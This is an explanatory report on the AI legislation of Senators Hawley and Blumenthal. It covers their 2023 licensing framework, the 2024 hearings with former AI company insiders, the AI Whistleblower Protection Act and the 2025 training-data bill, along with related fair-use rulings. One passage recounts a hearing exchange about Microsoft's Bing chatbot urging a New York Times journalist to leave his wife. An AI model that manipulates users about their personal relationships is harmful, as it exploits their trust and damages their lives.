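# The AI bills of Senators Hawley and Blumenthal after their 2023 licensing framework

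## The two senators and the 2023 framework

US senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, and Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, have worked together on federal law for artificial intelligence since 2023. In September of that year they published a short outline for an AI statute, the "Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act." Its first proposal was to require companies that build the most capable AI models to get a license from a new regulator. In 2025 the senators introduced three narrower bills. One would give people a right to sue over the data that companies use to train AI, another would make government testing of advanced models compulsory, and the third would keep minors away from companion chatbots.

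Axios' *Scoop* (2023) described Hawley as a right-wing populist and Blumenthal as a liberal, and called their alignment unusual. Both had served as attorney general of their state, the official who takes companies to court on the public's behalf, and Blumenthal told a hearing in September 2023 that they had "a deep and abiding affection" for the enforcement powers of that office. The transcript, which the Senate Judiciary Committee published as *Oversight of A.I.* (2025), also shows that social media was a major concern for both. Hawley said that Congress had handed social media over to the biggest corporations and called the result "nearly an unmitigated disaster," and Blumenthal warned that AI would be even harder to contain once it got loose.

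In 2023 and 2024, when Democrats held the Senate majority, Blumenthal chaired the Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. Hawley was its ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. A subcommittee chair can call hearings and choose most of the witnesses, and the two senators used that power to hold a series of hearings on AI. Republicans then won the majority, and in the Congress that opened in January 2025, Hawley became chair of the Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism, with Blumenthal as an ordinary member, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley, Durbin Announce Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Assignments for the 119th Congress*. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, took the lead posts on the privacy subcommittee, where Hawley and Blumenthal remained members.

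### From the hearings to the outline

Licensing came up at the subcommittee's first AI hearing, on May 16, 2023, where Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified. According to a summary by the law firm Akin Gump (2023), witnesses advocated licensing and transparency requirements, and members called for a new federal agency. In June, Hawley circulated his own five-point outline to colleagues. The joint framework followed on September 8, four days before the subcommittee's third AI hearing.

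Blumenthal presented the framework as a step toward a statute. He hoped to have a "detailed legislative proposal" ready by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). The senators never introduced the framework as a bill. It is a statement of about 500 words under five headings, without definitions, a schedule of penalties or a budget.

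### What the license would have covered

Under the official text, from the Office of Senator Blumenthal, two kinds of company would have had to register with an "independent oversight body." The first kind develops sophisticated general-purpose models; the senators' example was GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. The second develops models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. Even a small facial-recognition system would therefore have needed a license, though a small chatbot with no risky use probably would not.

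To hold a license, a developer would have had to register information about its models and maintain programs for managing risk, testing models before release, governing data and reporting harmful incidents. The oversight body could have audited applicants. It would also have worked with other enforcers, perhaps including state attorneys general, and reported on AI's effects on jobs and the rest of the economy. The senators wanted strong conflict-of-interest rules for its staff, since officials who hope to work in an industry may regulate it leniently.

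Under this scheme, developers would have tested their own models. Auditors could have checked that a company had a testing program, but the text did not provide for government engineers to test the model themselves.

The outline did not specify the regulator's name or its place in the government. Blumenthal wanted an entity with its own AI expertise that would work alongside existing agencies, and he told the September hearing that it could go by many names. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, agreed that one agency could not do everything. He said the Food and Drug Administration, for example, should keep approving drugs and learn to assess the AI in them.

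Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked Smith whether a company would need the license to train a model, sell access to one or deploy one. Smith answered that it would mostly be needed for deployment. He compared the process to civil aviation, in which the Federal Aviation Administration certifies a Boeing airplane as safe before an airline can fly it. A future model, which he called "GPT-12," would go through a similar check before release. He added that developers might also have to tell an authority when a training run begins and ends. Smith's proposal goes further than the senators' text, which ties the license to the programs a developer maintains and does not spell out a safety certificate for each model.

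William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker NVIDIA, preferred to regulate models according to the consequences of their use. He thought a model that decides on a medical procedure deserves scrutiny but one that controls a building's temperature does not. He also doubted that any government could control the creation of models, because even very large ones fit on a USB drive and people can train them anywhere in the world.

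Nobody at the hearing had a good answer on where to set the threshold. Smith described a hypothetical open-source model, built by an academic, that does only four things well, one of which is helping someone create a dangerous virus. A rule based only on size or cost would miss that model, but one broad enough to cover it might also cover researchers and startups who pose no danger. Smith also warned against making a license so hard to get that only a few big companies could have one, though Microsoft would have been among them. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, noted in its analysis of the framework that the government would have to define the key elements before it could license anyone.

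### Lawsuits, children and the rest

The framework's second heading is legal accountability. The senators wanted both the oversight body and injured people to be able to bring cases against AI companies whose systems breach privacy, violate civil rights or cause other harms that courts recognize. Injured people would do so through a private right of action, which lets them sue under a statute without waiting for an agency to act. The senators also wanted Congress to make clear that Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields online services from most lawsuits over content supplied by others, does not apply to AI. They had already proposed this in a separate bill earlier in 2023. They also called for direct bans on some harms, including nonconsensual sexual deepfakes of real people, AI-generated child sexual abuse material and election interference.

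Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, made the strongest case for this part at the September hearing. He told the senators that audits, assessments and certifications are necessary, but that companies turn them into box-checking exercises. He said none of them can replace liability when AI systems hurt people. He praised the framework for using many tools at once, but his warning applies fairly well to its first heading, where most of the license conditions are procedures of this kind.

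The senators also included child protection in the framework. Under the heading on consumers and kids, they wrote that Congress should impose strict limits on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, where children are involved, but they gave no details. Hawley was more specific at the hearing, where he pressed Smith to raise the minimum age for Microsoft's Bing chatbot from 13 to 18 and to verify users' ages. He brought up a *New York Times* journalist whom the chatbot had urged to leave his wife, and asked what it might tell a 13-year-old. Smith replied that the journalist had spent two hours trying to break the system and that Microsoft fixed the problem the next day. He would not commit to a new age limit because he did not want to deprive an eighth grader of help with algebra. This exchange took place two years before the senators introduced their bill on companion chatbots,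 and it covered the main points of the later dispute over that bill.

The same heading covers adults. The framework would have required companies that use AI in high-risk or consequential situations to install "safety brakes," such as telling people when AI makes a decision about them, and would have given people a right to a human review. It would also have given consumers control over how AI systems use their personal data, a principle the senators returned to in their 2025 bill on training data.

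On national security, the senators proposed export controls, sanctions and other restrictions to keep advanced AI models and hardware from China, Russia, other adversaries and countries that grossly violate human rights. On transparency, they wanted developers to disclose essential information about their models' training data, limits, accuracy and safety, and to give independent researchers the data needed to evaluate those models. Users would have had a right to know when they were dealing with an AI system, and providers would have had to watermark deepfakes or label them by other technical means. The oversight body would have kept a public database of models and serious incidents.

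The first document the senators published together included a right to sue and protections for children as well as licensing, so finding those two provisions in the 2025 bills is not, by itself, evidence of a new interest. But the senators also dropped licensing, which may be evidence that they changed course.

### Licensing, evaluation and liability compared

The bills differ mainly in when the law applies and what it can stop. Suppose Smith's GPT-12 could find flaws in power grid software well enough to help an attacker.

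Under licensing, the company applies for permission before releasing GPT-12. The regulator learns of the danger and refuses, so the model stays off the market until the company fixes it. If the danger comes to light only after release, the regulator can withdraw the license. The outcome depends on the regulator's judgment about which models need permission and what counts as safe. If the regulator works slowly or sets too strict a standard, it also delays harmless models.

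An evaluation mandate requires the company to submit GPT-12 to government testing, and the testers find and report its flaw-hunting ability. If the law requires only submission, the company can release the model anyway, and the public benefits in that the government knows what is coming. If the law also requires the model to pass, the mandate works much like a license. The senators' 2025 testing bill raises the question of which kind of mandate it would create. Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* reported that developers could not deploy a model until they complied with the program's requirements, while Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) described the evaluations as a source of feedback for developers and of evidence for later rules.

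With liability alone, no official sees GPT-12 before release. The company puts it on sale, an attacker uses it to cut the power to a hospital, and the hospital sues. A court decides whether the company was at fault, under whatever standard the statute sets, and how much it owes. Congress does not have to define a dangerous model in advance, and the fear of damages gives the company a reason to test carefully. But the hospital can sue only after it has lost power, and it must prove that the model contributed to the attack. In a large enough disaster, the company could also run out of money before it had paid everyone.

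Congress can combine licensing with liability. The 2023 framework included both, so the maker of a licensed AI model could still have been taken to court.

### How a bill moves through the Senate

Unlike a framework, a bill has formal standing in Congress from the day a senator introduces it and it receives a number. The Senate refers it to the committee that handles its subject, and most bills go no further, because the committee's chair is free to ignore them. If the chair takes a bill up, the committee holds a markup, a meeting at which members debate the text, amend it and vote. If a majority approves, the committee "reports" the bill to the full Senate, where it joins the calendar, the list of measures ready for the floor. The majority leader largely decides which of them come to a vote. The Senate can pass a bill quickly if no senator objects. If one does, supporters generally need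 60 of the 100 votes to end debate, though a simple majority is enough for final passage. That threshold makes support from both parties a crucial first step, as Solender (2026) noted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. The House of Representatives must then pass the same text, and the president must sign it or Congress must override a veto. All of this must happen within one two-year Congress. The present one ends on January 3, 2027, and any of the senators' bills that have not become law by then will lapse. Their sponsors would have to reintroduce them under new numbers and start again with referral to a committee.

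## The 2024 hearings and what came of them

Blumenthal and Hawley held three more AI hearings in 2024, but they did not introduce a bill based on their framework. Their subcommittee took up journalism in January and election deepfakes in April, and it heard from former AI company insiders in September. The September session was the subcommittee's sixth on AI in that Congress, according to *Blumenthal and Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, from Blumenthal's office. Eight months after that hearing, Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced a bill on one of the witnesses' main requests, protection for AI workers who report dangers.

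### Journalism and elections

The witnesses on January 10 included Roger Lynch, chief executive of the magazine publisher Condé Nast, and the heads of trade groups for news publishers and broadcasters, according to Akin Gump's *Summary of Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law Hearing* (2024). Blumenthal complained that Meta, Google and OpenAI were training models on the work of newspapers and authors without paying or crediting them, TIME reported. Hawley wanted to protect more than the press, and asked how bloggers and "the working mom at home" could enforce their rights over their work and data, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley Calls on Congress to Protect Americans' Work Products & Images* (2024). The senators proposed an answer in their 2025 training-data bill.

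At the April 16 hearing on election deepfakes, Hawley criticized the Senate's Democratic leaders for not bringing AI bills to the floor, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley Urges Senate Leadership to Protect Americans and U.S. Elections* (2024). By September, Klobuchar was blaming the Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, for blocking two bills that the Rules Committee had approved. She had written one with Hawley to ban deceptive deepfakes of candidates, and the other with Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican, to require labels on political ads made with AI. Neither bill got a floor vote before the election, even though both had bipartisan sponsors and were much smaller measures than a licensing regime.

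### What the insiders described

Two of the four witnesses on September 17 had been at OpenAI. Helen Toner, of CSET, had sat on its nonprofit board from 2021 until November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman, who returned within days. William Saunders had spent three years there researching how people can understand and control AI systems, and had resigned in February 2024. Margaret Mitchell, a computer scientist, had worked at Microsoft and Google. She was now at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, but spoke for herself. David Evan Harris had worked on the civic integrity and responsible AI teams at Facebook and its parent company, Meta, from 2018 to 2023. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024) is a record of the session.

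Toner explained how a company can set up a safety process and then bypass it. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint deployment safety board for Microsoft's use of OpenAI's models. She said that in the board's early days, Microsoft launched GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without the board's approval. She also described concerns inside OpenAI that the company had not fully kept its safety commitments before launching GPT-4o, a model with a voice assistant. OpenAI released the model the day before a Google event that it knew might upstage the launch.

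Hawley wanted to know whether Altman had misled the Senate. He read out Altman's assurance that OpenAI tests every new system extensively and brings in outside experts before release, and asked Toner whether it was accurate. She said one could accurately describe the company that way, but she was concerned about who decides how much testing is enough, and whether the safety team joins a project at the start or gets a couple of weeks before the launch. Her concern is a better argument for regulation than an accusation of lying, because a company could keep every promise Altman made and still release a dangerous model.

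Saunders said that for long periods OpenAI had security weaknesses that would have let him, or hundreds of other employees, steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. He said the company often promised customers a release date before deciding how much safety work to do. He also said OpenAI's o1 model, announced a few days earlier, could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. He saw at least a 10 percent chance of something "catastrophically dangerous" within about three years.

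Mitchell and Harris described how working on safety affects careers. Harris said an acquaintance had told him he would never join a team like civic integrity, because its best result is that nothing happens, and nobody can put that in a performance review. Mitchell said that people who work on safety therefore win fewer promotions and seldom rise high enough to change how a company works. She added that a responsible AI team gives a company something to tell senators about, but that its members are usually absent when the company makes critical decisions. Harris said that neither of his old teams at Meta still existed.

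The subcommittee called nobody from the companies to reply, and Toner took her two examples from public reporting. Saunders spoke from experience about OpenAI's security. All four witnesses had seen commercial pressure weaken safety work, and at several companies, so this part of the testimony is hard to attribute to one person's quarrel with an employer.

### What they wanted from Congress

Toner proposed six "light touch" measures: transparency rules for developers of high-stakes systems, research on measuring AI and making it safe, outside audits, whistleblower protection, more technical expertise in government, and clearer rules on who is liable for harm. Saunders wanted independent testing before and after release, with the results shared. He thought stricter requirements should begin only when tests show that a system has a dangerous capability. He also endorsed the independent oversight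 body and the transparency rules in the senators' framework.

Mitchell asked for federal research money and mandatory documentation of models and data. She wanted the government to set goals, such as fairness or privacy, and require developers to show they had met them, but to let developers choose the methods. A rule on methods, such as a ban on inferring people's gender, could stop a developer from checking whether a model discriminates by gender.

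Harris went furthest, asking for licensing, registration, liability and hard-to-remove marks on AI-generated content. He opposed any exemption for models with openly available weights, the numbers that make a trained model work, because a developer cannot take them back after release. He also warned the senators about lobbyists, whom he had seen persuade California legislators at the last minute to replace "shall" with "may," making a requirement optional.

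Harris was the only witness who argued for licensing at the hearing. Blumenthal listed licensing first when he summarized the framework, though he said that enforcement was "absolutely key" for him as a former prosecutor. Hawley did not mention licensing. He asked about Altman's record and about China, which he said earlier witnesses had used as a reason for Congress to do "little to nothing." Toner replied that China regulates its own AI companies fairly heavily and has trouble getting advanced chips because of US export controls.

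John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked what good a license would do. Harris compared AI developers to doctors and lawyers, who can lose the right to practice if they violate their profession's code. When Kennedy asked what the code for AI would contain, Harris said that systems should not harm people, discriminate against them or give them harmful advice. These are reasonable aims, but a regulator could not use them to decide whether to license a particular model. Kennedy then asked why existing liability law was not enough. Toner answered that it is unclear which of the companies between a model's developer and its user should be responsible for unintended harm, and that liability had not worked especially well for software security.

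Dick Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, doubted whether officials would understand the industry well enough to regulate it. Mitchell thought the government could hire the right people, but noted that big technology companies were offering million-dollar pay packages. Toner said that impossible hiring procedures and very old computers also kept people away. The US AI Safety Institute, then part of the Commerce Department, had recently agreed with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before and after release. Toner welcomed the agreement but said its success would depend on what the testers could access and when. The companies had joined voluntarily, but the AI Risk Evaluation Act, which the senators introduced a year later, would make testing compulsory.

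### No joint bill, and two rival plans

After Durbin praised the framework, Blumenthal said he would not hold him to supporting the bill until Durbin had seen its text, which Blumenthal hoped would be available "very, very shortly." At the end of the hearing, Blumenthal said he wanted a light touch, but then compared his standard to the Food and Drug Administration's requirement that new drugs be safe and effective. The FDA's approval system for drugs is one of the strictest in the US government, so a year after the framework, Blumenthal, its main sponsor, still had not settled how demanding the law should be. No bill text appeared before that Congress ended on January 3, 2025.

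Other senators published their own plans. On the day of the April deepfakes hearing, Republicans Mitt Romney of Utah and Jerry Moran of Kansas, Democrat Jack Reed of Rhode Island and independent Angus King of Maine released a framework on extreme risks. It covered only the danger of the most advanced models helping someone carry out a biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attack, and it too included licensing before release. In May, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, and three colleagues published the Senate's AI roadmap. The roadmap called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on nonmilitary AI research and left most of the regulation to the committees, including when to require testing before release. Neither Blumenthal nor Hawley mentioned the roadmap or the Romney plan at the September hearing. In December, Romney's group turned its plan into a bill, the Preserving American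 Dominance in AI Act, which would have set up a review office in the Commerce Department. Romney was about to retire, only two weeks of the session remained, and the bill expired at the end of that Congress.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Saunders told the subcommittee that OpenAI had asked every departing employee to sign an agreement not to criticize the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused would lose their equity. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, another OpenAI researcher, refused and put nearly $2 million at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

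Most whistleblower laws for private companies protect people who report illegal conduct. Toner pointed out that these laws do not help much in an industry with so few rules, because a worrying practice may be legal. Blumenthal called that point "really important."

Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, S. 1792, on May 15, 2025, with Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, as its leading cosponsor. Hawley was an original cosponsor, but Blumenthal was not, even though he had led the discussion of whistleblowers at the hearing. BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service, does not list Blumenthal among the bill's seven sponsors.

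The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would bar employers from punishing workers for reporting an "AI security vulnerability," a lapse that could let someone steal technology at or near the state of the art. It would also protect reports of an "AI violation," which includes any breach of federal law connected with AI and any failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Such a danger counts even if nobody has broken a law, which addresses Toner's objection. Sayidali and colleagues note that California's SB 53, by comparison, protects safety warnings only if the risk is catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage.

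Suppose an engineer finds a security hole like the ones Saunders described. She can report it to her manager, to a colleague with the power to fix it, to a regulator or law enforcement agency, or to a member of Congress. She only has to reasonably believe that the problem is real. If the company fires her for reporting it, she has 90 days to file a complaint with the secretary of labor under the procedure for airline whistleblowers. She has to show that her report contributed to the firing. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway. This burden matters because an employer can nearly always point to some other reason.

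The engineer can sue in federal court and have a jury hear the case if the Labor Department has not made a final decision within 180 days and she has not delayed the case in bad faith. If she wins, she gets her job back with the same seniority, double her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. No contract can take these rights away, so the company could not use a nondisparagement agreement or a forced arbitration clause to block her claim.

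But S. 1792 would not protect a worker for going to a journalist or posting a warning online, so it would not have given Kokotajlo the freedom he wanted to warn the public. It also would not create the clear point of contact in government that Saunders had asked for. Its remedies do not mention equity, so a worker who lost stock would probably have to claim it as damages.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, found further gaps in the bill. Outside evaluators who test models under contract might have no protection, although they are among the people best placed to notice a danger. Employees who report violations of state AI law might also be unprotected, because the bill's definition mentions only federal law. To be protected, an employee who reported a breach of SB 53 would have to show that it also involved a substantial and specific danger. This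 gap is serious because most American AI law currently comes from the states.

Grassley chairs the Judiciary Committee, but the Senate referred his bill to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. As of May 2026, BillTrack50 showed no action since the referral. In June 2026, Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. The amendment would let them bypass the committee, but the Senate would have to adopt it and negotiators from both chambers would have to keep it in the final text.

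## The July 2025 bill on training data and the right to sue

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their training-data bill, S. 2367, on July 21, 2025, the first of their three bills that year. It would create a federal tort (a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue) for using someone's personal data or copyrighted work without permission. The bill keeps the 2023 framework's private right of action and its idea that people should control their own data, but it contains no licensing or government testing.

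Hawley and Blumenthal emphasized different parts of the bill in *Hawley, Blumenthal Unveil Bipartisan Bill Empowering Working Americans to Sue Big Tech* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025). Hawley spoke mostly about AI companies robbing artists and writers, and Blumenthal spoke about privacy. Both descriptions are accurate because the bill gives novels and browsing histories the same protection.

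### The hearing on pirated books

Five days before introducing the bill, Hawley chaired a hearing of his crime subcommittee on AI companies' use of copyrighted works. The transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Too Big to Prosecute?* (2026), lists only Hawley, Durbin and Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, as present. A lawyer, a novelist and three professors testified, but nobody from an AI company did.

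Most of the evidence came from Maxwell Pritt, a lawyer for authors suing Meta. He said Meta had taken well over 200 terabytes of books and articles from pirate sites, about 20 times the size of the Library of Congress's printed collection. At least 12 of the books were by members of the subcommittee. Meta got the files by torrenting, a form of file sharing in which downloaders' computers also send pieces of the files to others, so Meta also passed on more than 40 terabytes.

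According to Pritt, Meta had first assigned two employees to look for licenses part-time, and had considered spending tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on them. It decided that licensing would take too long, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, approved the use of pirated works instead. Hawley displayed internal Meta messages on posters. One engineer had written, "I don't think we should use pirated material." Another explained that the team was keeping the file sharing off Facebook's servers so that nobody could trace it. Durbin added that Anthropic had pirated more than 7 million books.

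Hawley sometimes overstated this. He said the companies had taken every book ever written, while Pritt spoke of many millions of works. He also thought an engineer's remark about not letting "the bad guys" win was about China, until Pritt told him it probably meant OpenAI and other competitors. But the central facts came from Meta's own documents, and Edward Lee, a law professor at Santa Clara University and the only witness to argue that AI training can be fair use, did not dispute them. Lee said Meta's lawyers had also advised on whether the copying was lawful, and that no earlier court had decided the question, but he conceded that sharing the files "may well be infringement."

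The evidence of harm to authors was less direct. In 2020, Michael Smith, an economist of technology at Carnegie Mellon University, and his colleagues reviewed more than 40 published papers on piracy and concluded that it reduces creators' income and, with it, investment in new work. Smith applied these findings to AI training by analogy. The studies predate AI chatbots, and a company that downloads a novel to train a model differs from a reader who downloads it instead of buying it.

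The novelist David Baldacci said his son had asked ChatGPT for a plot in his father's style and within seconds got three pages with Baldacci's twists and character names. Baldacci said he felt as if someone had "backed up a truck to my imagination." Lee answered that authors who can get a model to produce such copies should include them in their lawsuits, because both judges who had ruled on the issue found no evidence of infringing output.

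The hearing was about piracy, but the bill would make a company liable for training a model on books without their authors' consent, even if it had bought every copy. At the hearing, Bhamati Viswanathan of New England Law School told the senators that they might not need a new statute, since companies could license what they use. Hawley ended by saying that if Meta's conduct was not infringement, "Congress needs to do something."

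### What data the bill covers

The *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act* (2025) would impose liability on anyone who "appropriates, uses, collects, processes, sells, or otherwise exploits" a person's covered data without consent. Covered data includes any information that someone could reasonably link to a specific individual. The bill lists names and other identifying details, device and advertising IDs, IP addresses, locations, biometric information such as face scans, browsing histories and purchases.

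The bill also covers inferences. If a store infers from a customer's purchases that she is pregnant, both the inference and the purchases are covered data, even though she never told the store.

The bill also covers copyrighted work created by an individual, even if the author has not registered it with the Copyright Office. Under existing law, an American author generally has to register a work before suing over it, and few people register a blog post or a photograph. The bill would therefore help amateurs more than professionals.

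Because the right belongs to individuals, a publisher could not sue in its own name. Condé Nast, whose chief executive testified to the senators in January 2024, would have no claim over its magazines' articles. Its staff writers might have one, even though their employer usually owns the copyright, because the right depends on who generated the work.

The tort expressly covers training a generative AI system that its provider sells, rents, licenses or otherwise uses, and using such a system to generate a person's covered data, including content that "imitates, replicates, or is substantially derived from" that data. Copyright protects an author's expression but not style, whereas the word "imitates" could give Baldacci a claim over a convincing pastiche that copied none of his sentences.

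The tort would also apply outside AI, for example to a broker that sells people's location histories. The bill has no exemption for small businesses, researchers or the press. Read literally, it would make a newspaper liable for reporting a politician's purchases without permission, though a court would probably refuse to apply it that way because of the First Amendment.

### When consent counts

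Consent would have to be specific to the use and given in advance, freely and with enough information, through a clear, affirmative act. A company could not treat silence as agreement or rely on consent it got through coercion or deception.

Companies also could not make consent a condition of using a service if they want more data than the service reasonably needs. A map app could require a user's location to give her directions, but it could not also require her to let it train a chatbot on her trips. This rule would disrupt the usual arrangement for free online services, in which users give up their data in exchange for access.

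A company that wants to pass data to others has to name each recipient in a notice separate from its privacy policy and terms of service. It also has to make sure the person sees and acknowledges the notice, and a link is not enough. A social network that planned to sell its users' posts to three AI developers would have to name all three.

In court, the company has to prove that it had the author's consent. The author would still have to show that the company used her work, but the bill does not require developers to publish their training data. A separate bill from Welch and Blackburn, the TRAIN Act, would make developers disclose training material to a creator who reasonably suspects infringement.

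### Who can sue, and for how much

The bill would let individuals sue anyone who used their data without consent, in federal or state court. They could also sue anyone who aided and abetted the use, which might include a firm that knowingly supplied pirated books to a developer. The 2023 framework would also have let the oversight body bring cases, but this bill can be enforced only through private lawsuits.

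Many companies' terms of service require customers to take disputes to a private arbitrator, individually rather than as a group. For claims under the bill, courts could not enforce any such agreement made before the dispute arose. A judge would decide whether the ban applied, even if the contract left that decision to the arbitrator. The bill makes a limited exception for arbitration clauses in union contracts.

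The ban on forced arbitration matters because most individual claims would be small. A winning plaintiff would receive the largest of three amounts: her actual losses, three times the company's profits from her data, or $1,000. The court could also order the company to stop, award her legal fees and costs, and add punitive damages, which the bill does not cap.

Suppose the bill becomes law and a developer then trains a model on 5 million works, including ten novels by one author, without her consent. She can show that a license would have brought her $500 per book, so her actual losses are $5,000. The developer makes $1 billion in profit from the model. If a court divides that profit equally among the works, her novels account for $2,000, and three times that is $6,000. The bill does not specify whether the third amount, the $1,000 minimum, is per person or per work, so the court would have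 to decide. She gets $6,000 if it is per person, but if it is per work, the minimum for her ten novels is $10,000 and she gets that.

The profit figure is the weakest part of the calculation, because there is no agreed method for working out how much of a model's profit comes from one novel, and a developer that loses money has no profit to triple. Under existing law, an author who registered her books in time can already generally claim at least $750 for each one infringed, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. The bill's benefit to her would be a better chance of winning, because the company could no longer rely on fair use.

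If 500,000 authors brought a class action, the minimum damages would be $500 million. If 200 million Americans sued because their posts or personal details were in the training set, the minimum would be $200 billion. The senators talked mainly about books when they promoted the bill, but its privacy provisions are the greater danger to an AI company.

The bill sets a national minimum for this tort and leaves existing state law in place rather than preempting it, so a state could offer its residents stronger rights or larger damages. Illinois, for example, already lets people claim $5,000 or more when a company recklessly misuses their fingerprints or face scans, and its residents would keep that right.

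### Fair use and where the courts stand

Fair use is the part of copyright law that allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much was copied, and the effect on the original's market. Copying is more likely to be fair if it is "transformative," meaning it serves a new purpose. AI companies argue that training is transformative because a model learns patterns from books and does not replace them.

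The bill would avoid this argument by creating a separate ground for suing. Fair use is a defense to copyright infringement, but the only defense the bill lists is consent. A company could therefore win a copyright case and lose under S. 2367 on the same facts.

But the bill does not mention fair use, so companies could argue that the defense still applies. They could point out that courts are reluctant to conclude that Congress has overridden an older law without saying so, and that the Supreme Court has described fair use as one of copyright's built-in protections for free speech. Adding a sentence to the bill that rules out the defense would answer the first point but not the second.

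The bill's effect would depend on how courts rule under existing law. Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on generative AI in June 2025, a few weeks before the hearing. Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reported that William Alsup found Anthropic's training on books to be fair use, but not its building of a permanent library of pirated copies. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against thirteen authors. He found Meta's use highly transformative, and the plaintiffs had offered no evidence of harm to their market, according to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026).

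Neither ruling gives AI companies a general right to train on books. Chhabria suggested that a model might harm authors by flooding the market with competing books, so other authors with better evidence could win. He also did not decide whether Meta broke the law by sharing pirated files.

In July 2026, a judge gave final approval to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement, rejecting arguments that the sum was too small, The Korea Times' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) reported. The settlement covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, according to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). For ten books, that comes to about $30,000, several times what the novelist in the example would get under the bill before punitive damages. But Anthropic paid for pirating books. Under Alsup's ruling, it would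 have owed nothing for training on books it had bought, whereas the bill would create liability for that training.

In the first appeals decision on AI training, on September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, ruled for the information company Thomson Reuters against Ross Intelligence, a startup that had built an AI tool for legal research. Ross had trained the tool on questions that its contractors wrote from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* that the court found Ross's use "minimally transformative, at best," because both products helped people find relevant law and Ross wanted to replace Westlaw. Ross could have used some ten million free court opinions instead. Using the headnotes was quicker, but the court said that "ease is not a justification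 for copying."

That sentence could hurt a company like Meta, which gave up on licensing because it took too long. The rest of the decision is less useful to novelists. Ross's tool found existing text and wrote none of its own, and the court stressed that this was not a generative AI case. The ruling also does not bind judges in California or New York, where authors have brought the best-known suits. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reported that copyright lawyers still expected pending AI suits to test the reach of the court's reasoning almost immediately. Authors Alliance, which advocates for authors, called the decision a disservice to fair use in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026).

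The next important ruling may come from New York, where a federal judge is handling a large group of suits against OpenAI and Microsoft. In September 2026, Microsoft asked for a judgment that training on books and news articles is fair use, according to Law360's *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use*.

### The arguments against the bill

Requiring consent is easier to defend for books than for the whole internet. Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, told the New York court that licensing content at internet scale is impossible. He was writing about copyright, and the bill would require even more. One discussion thread might contain posts by 200 people and personal details of 50 others, and a developer would need separate consent from each of them.

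The Copyright Alliance (2026), a group that represents copyright owners, told the same court that robust markets for AI training licenses already exist. Pritt answered at the hearing that companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars on staff and data centers can afford to pay authors. The Anthropic settlement supports them on books, since authors or publishers claimed about 91 percent of the titles. Durbin said that when he owned a restaurant, he paid two music organizations a monthly fee to cover the songs that bands played. A similar organization could sell licenses for books, but it could not consent for people who had never joined, so the objection holds for most of the personal data on the internet. The senators could meet much of the objection by writing separate rules for creative works and personal data.

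Lee's main argument was that Congress should leave copyright law unchanged for now. Forty-four lawsuits were pending, and he thought judges could use the fair use doctrine to balance authors' interests against innovation case by case. A flat rule requiring consent would end that balancing and treat a university lab that trains a small model and puts it online much like a company that sells a chatbot to millions.

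Viswanathan replied that fair use exists for purposes such as education, criticism and commentary, and that mass copying from pirate sites has little in common with them. Hawley said that companies should not be able to ask for fairness after stealing the books. Lee's answer was that the Supreme Court has cited an article arguing that fair use is not only for the well-behaved. Viswanathan's and Hawley's replies are strong on piracy but do not explain why a company that pays for its copies should also lose the fair use defense. Smith gave a better reply, saying that an author negotiating with an AI company now has a gun to her head because the company can take the work anyway if she refuses its offer. A right to refuse would change that negotiation even for books that the company could buy in a shop.

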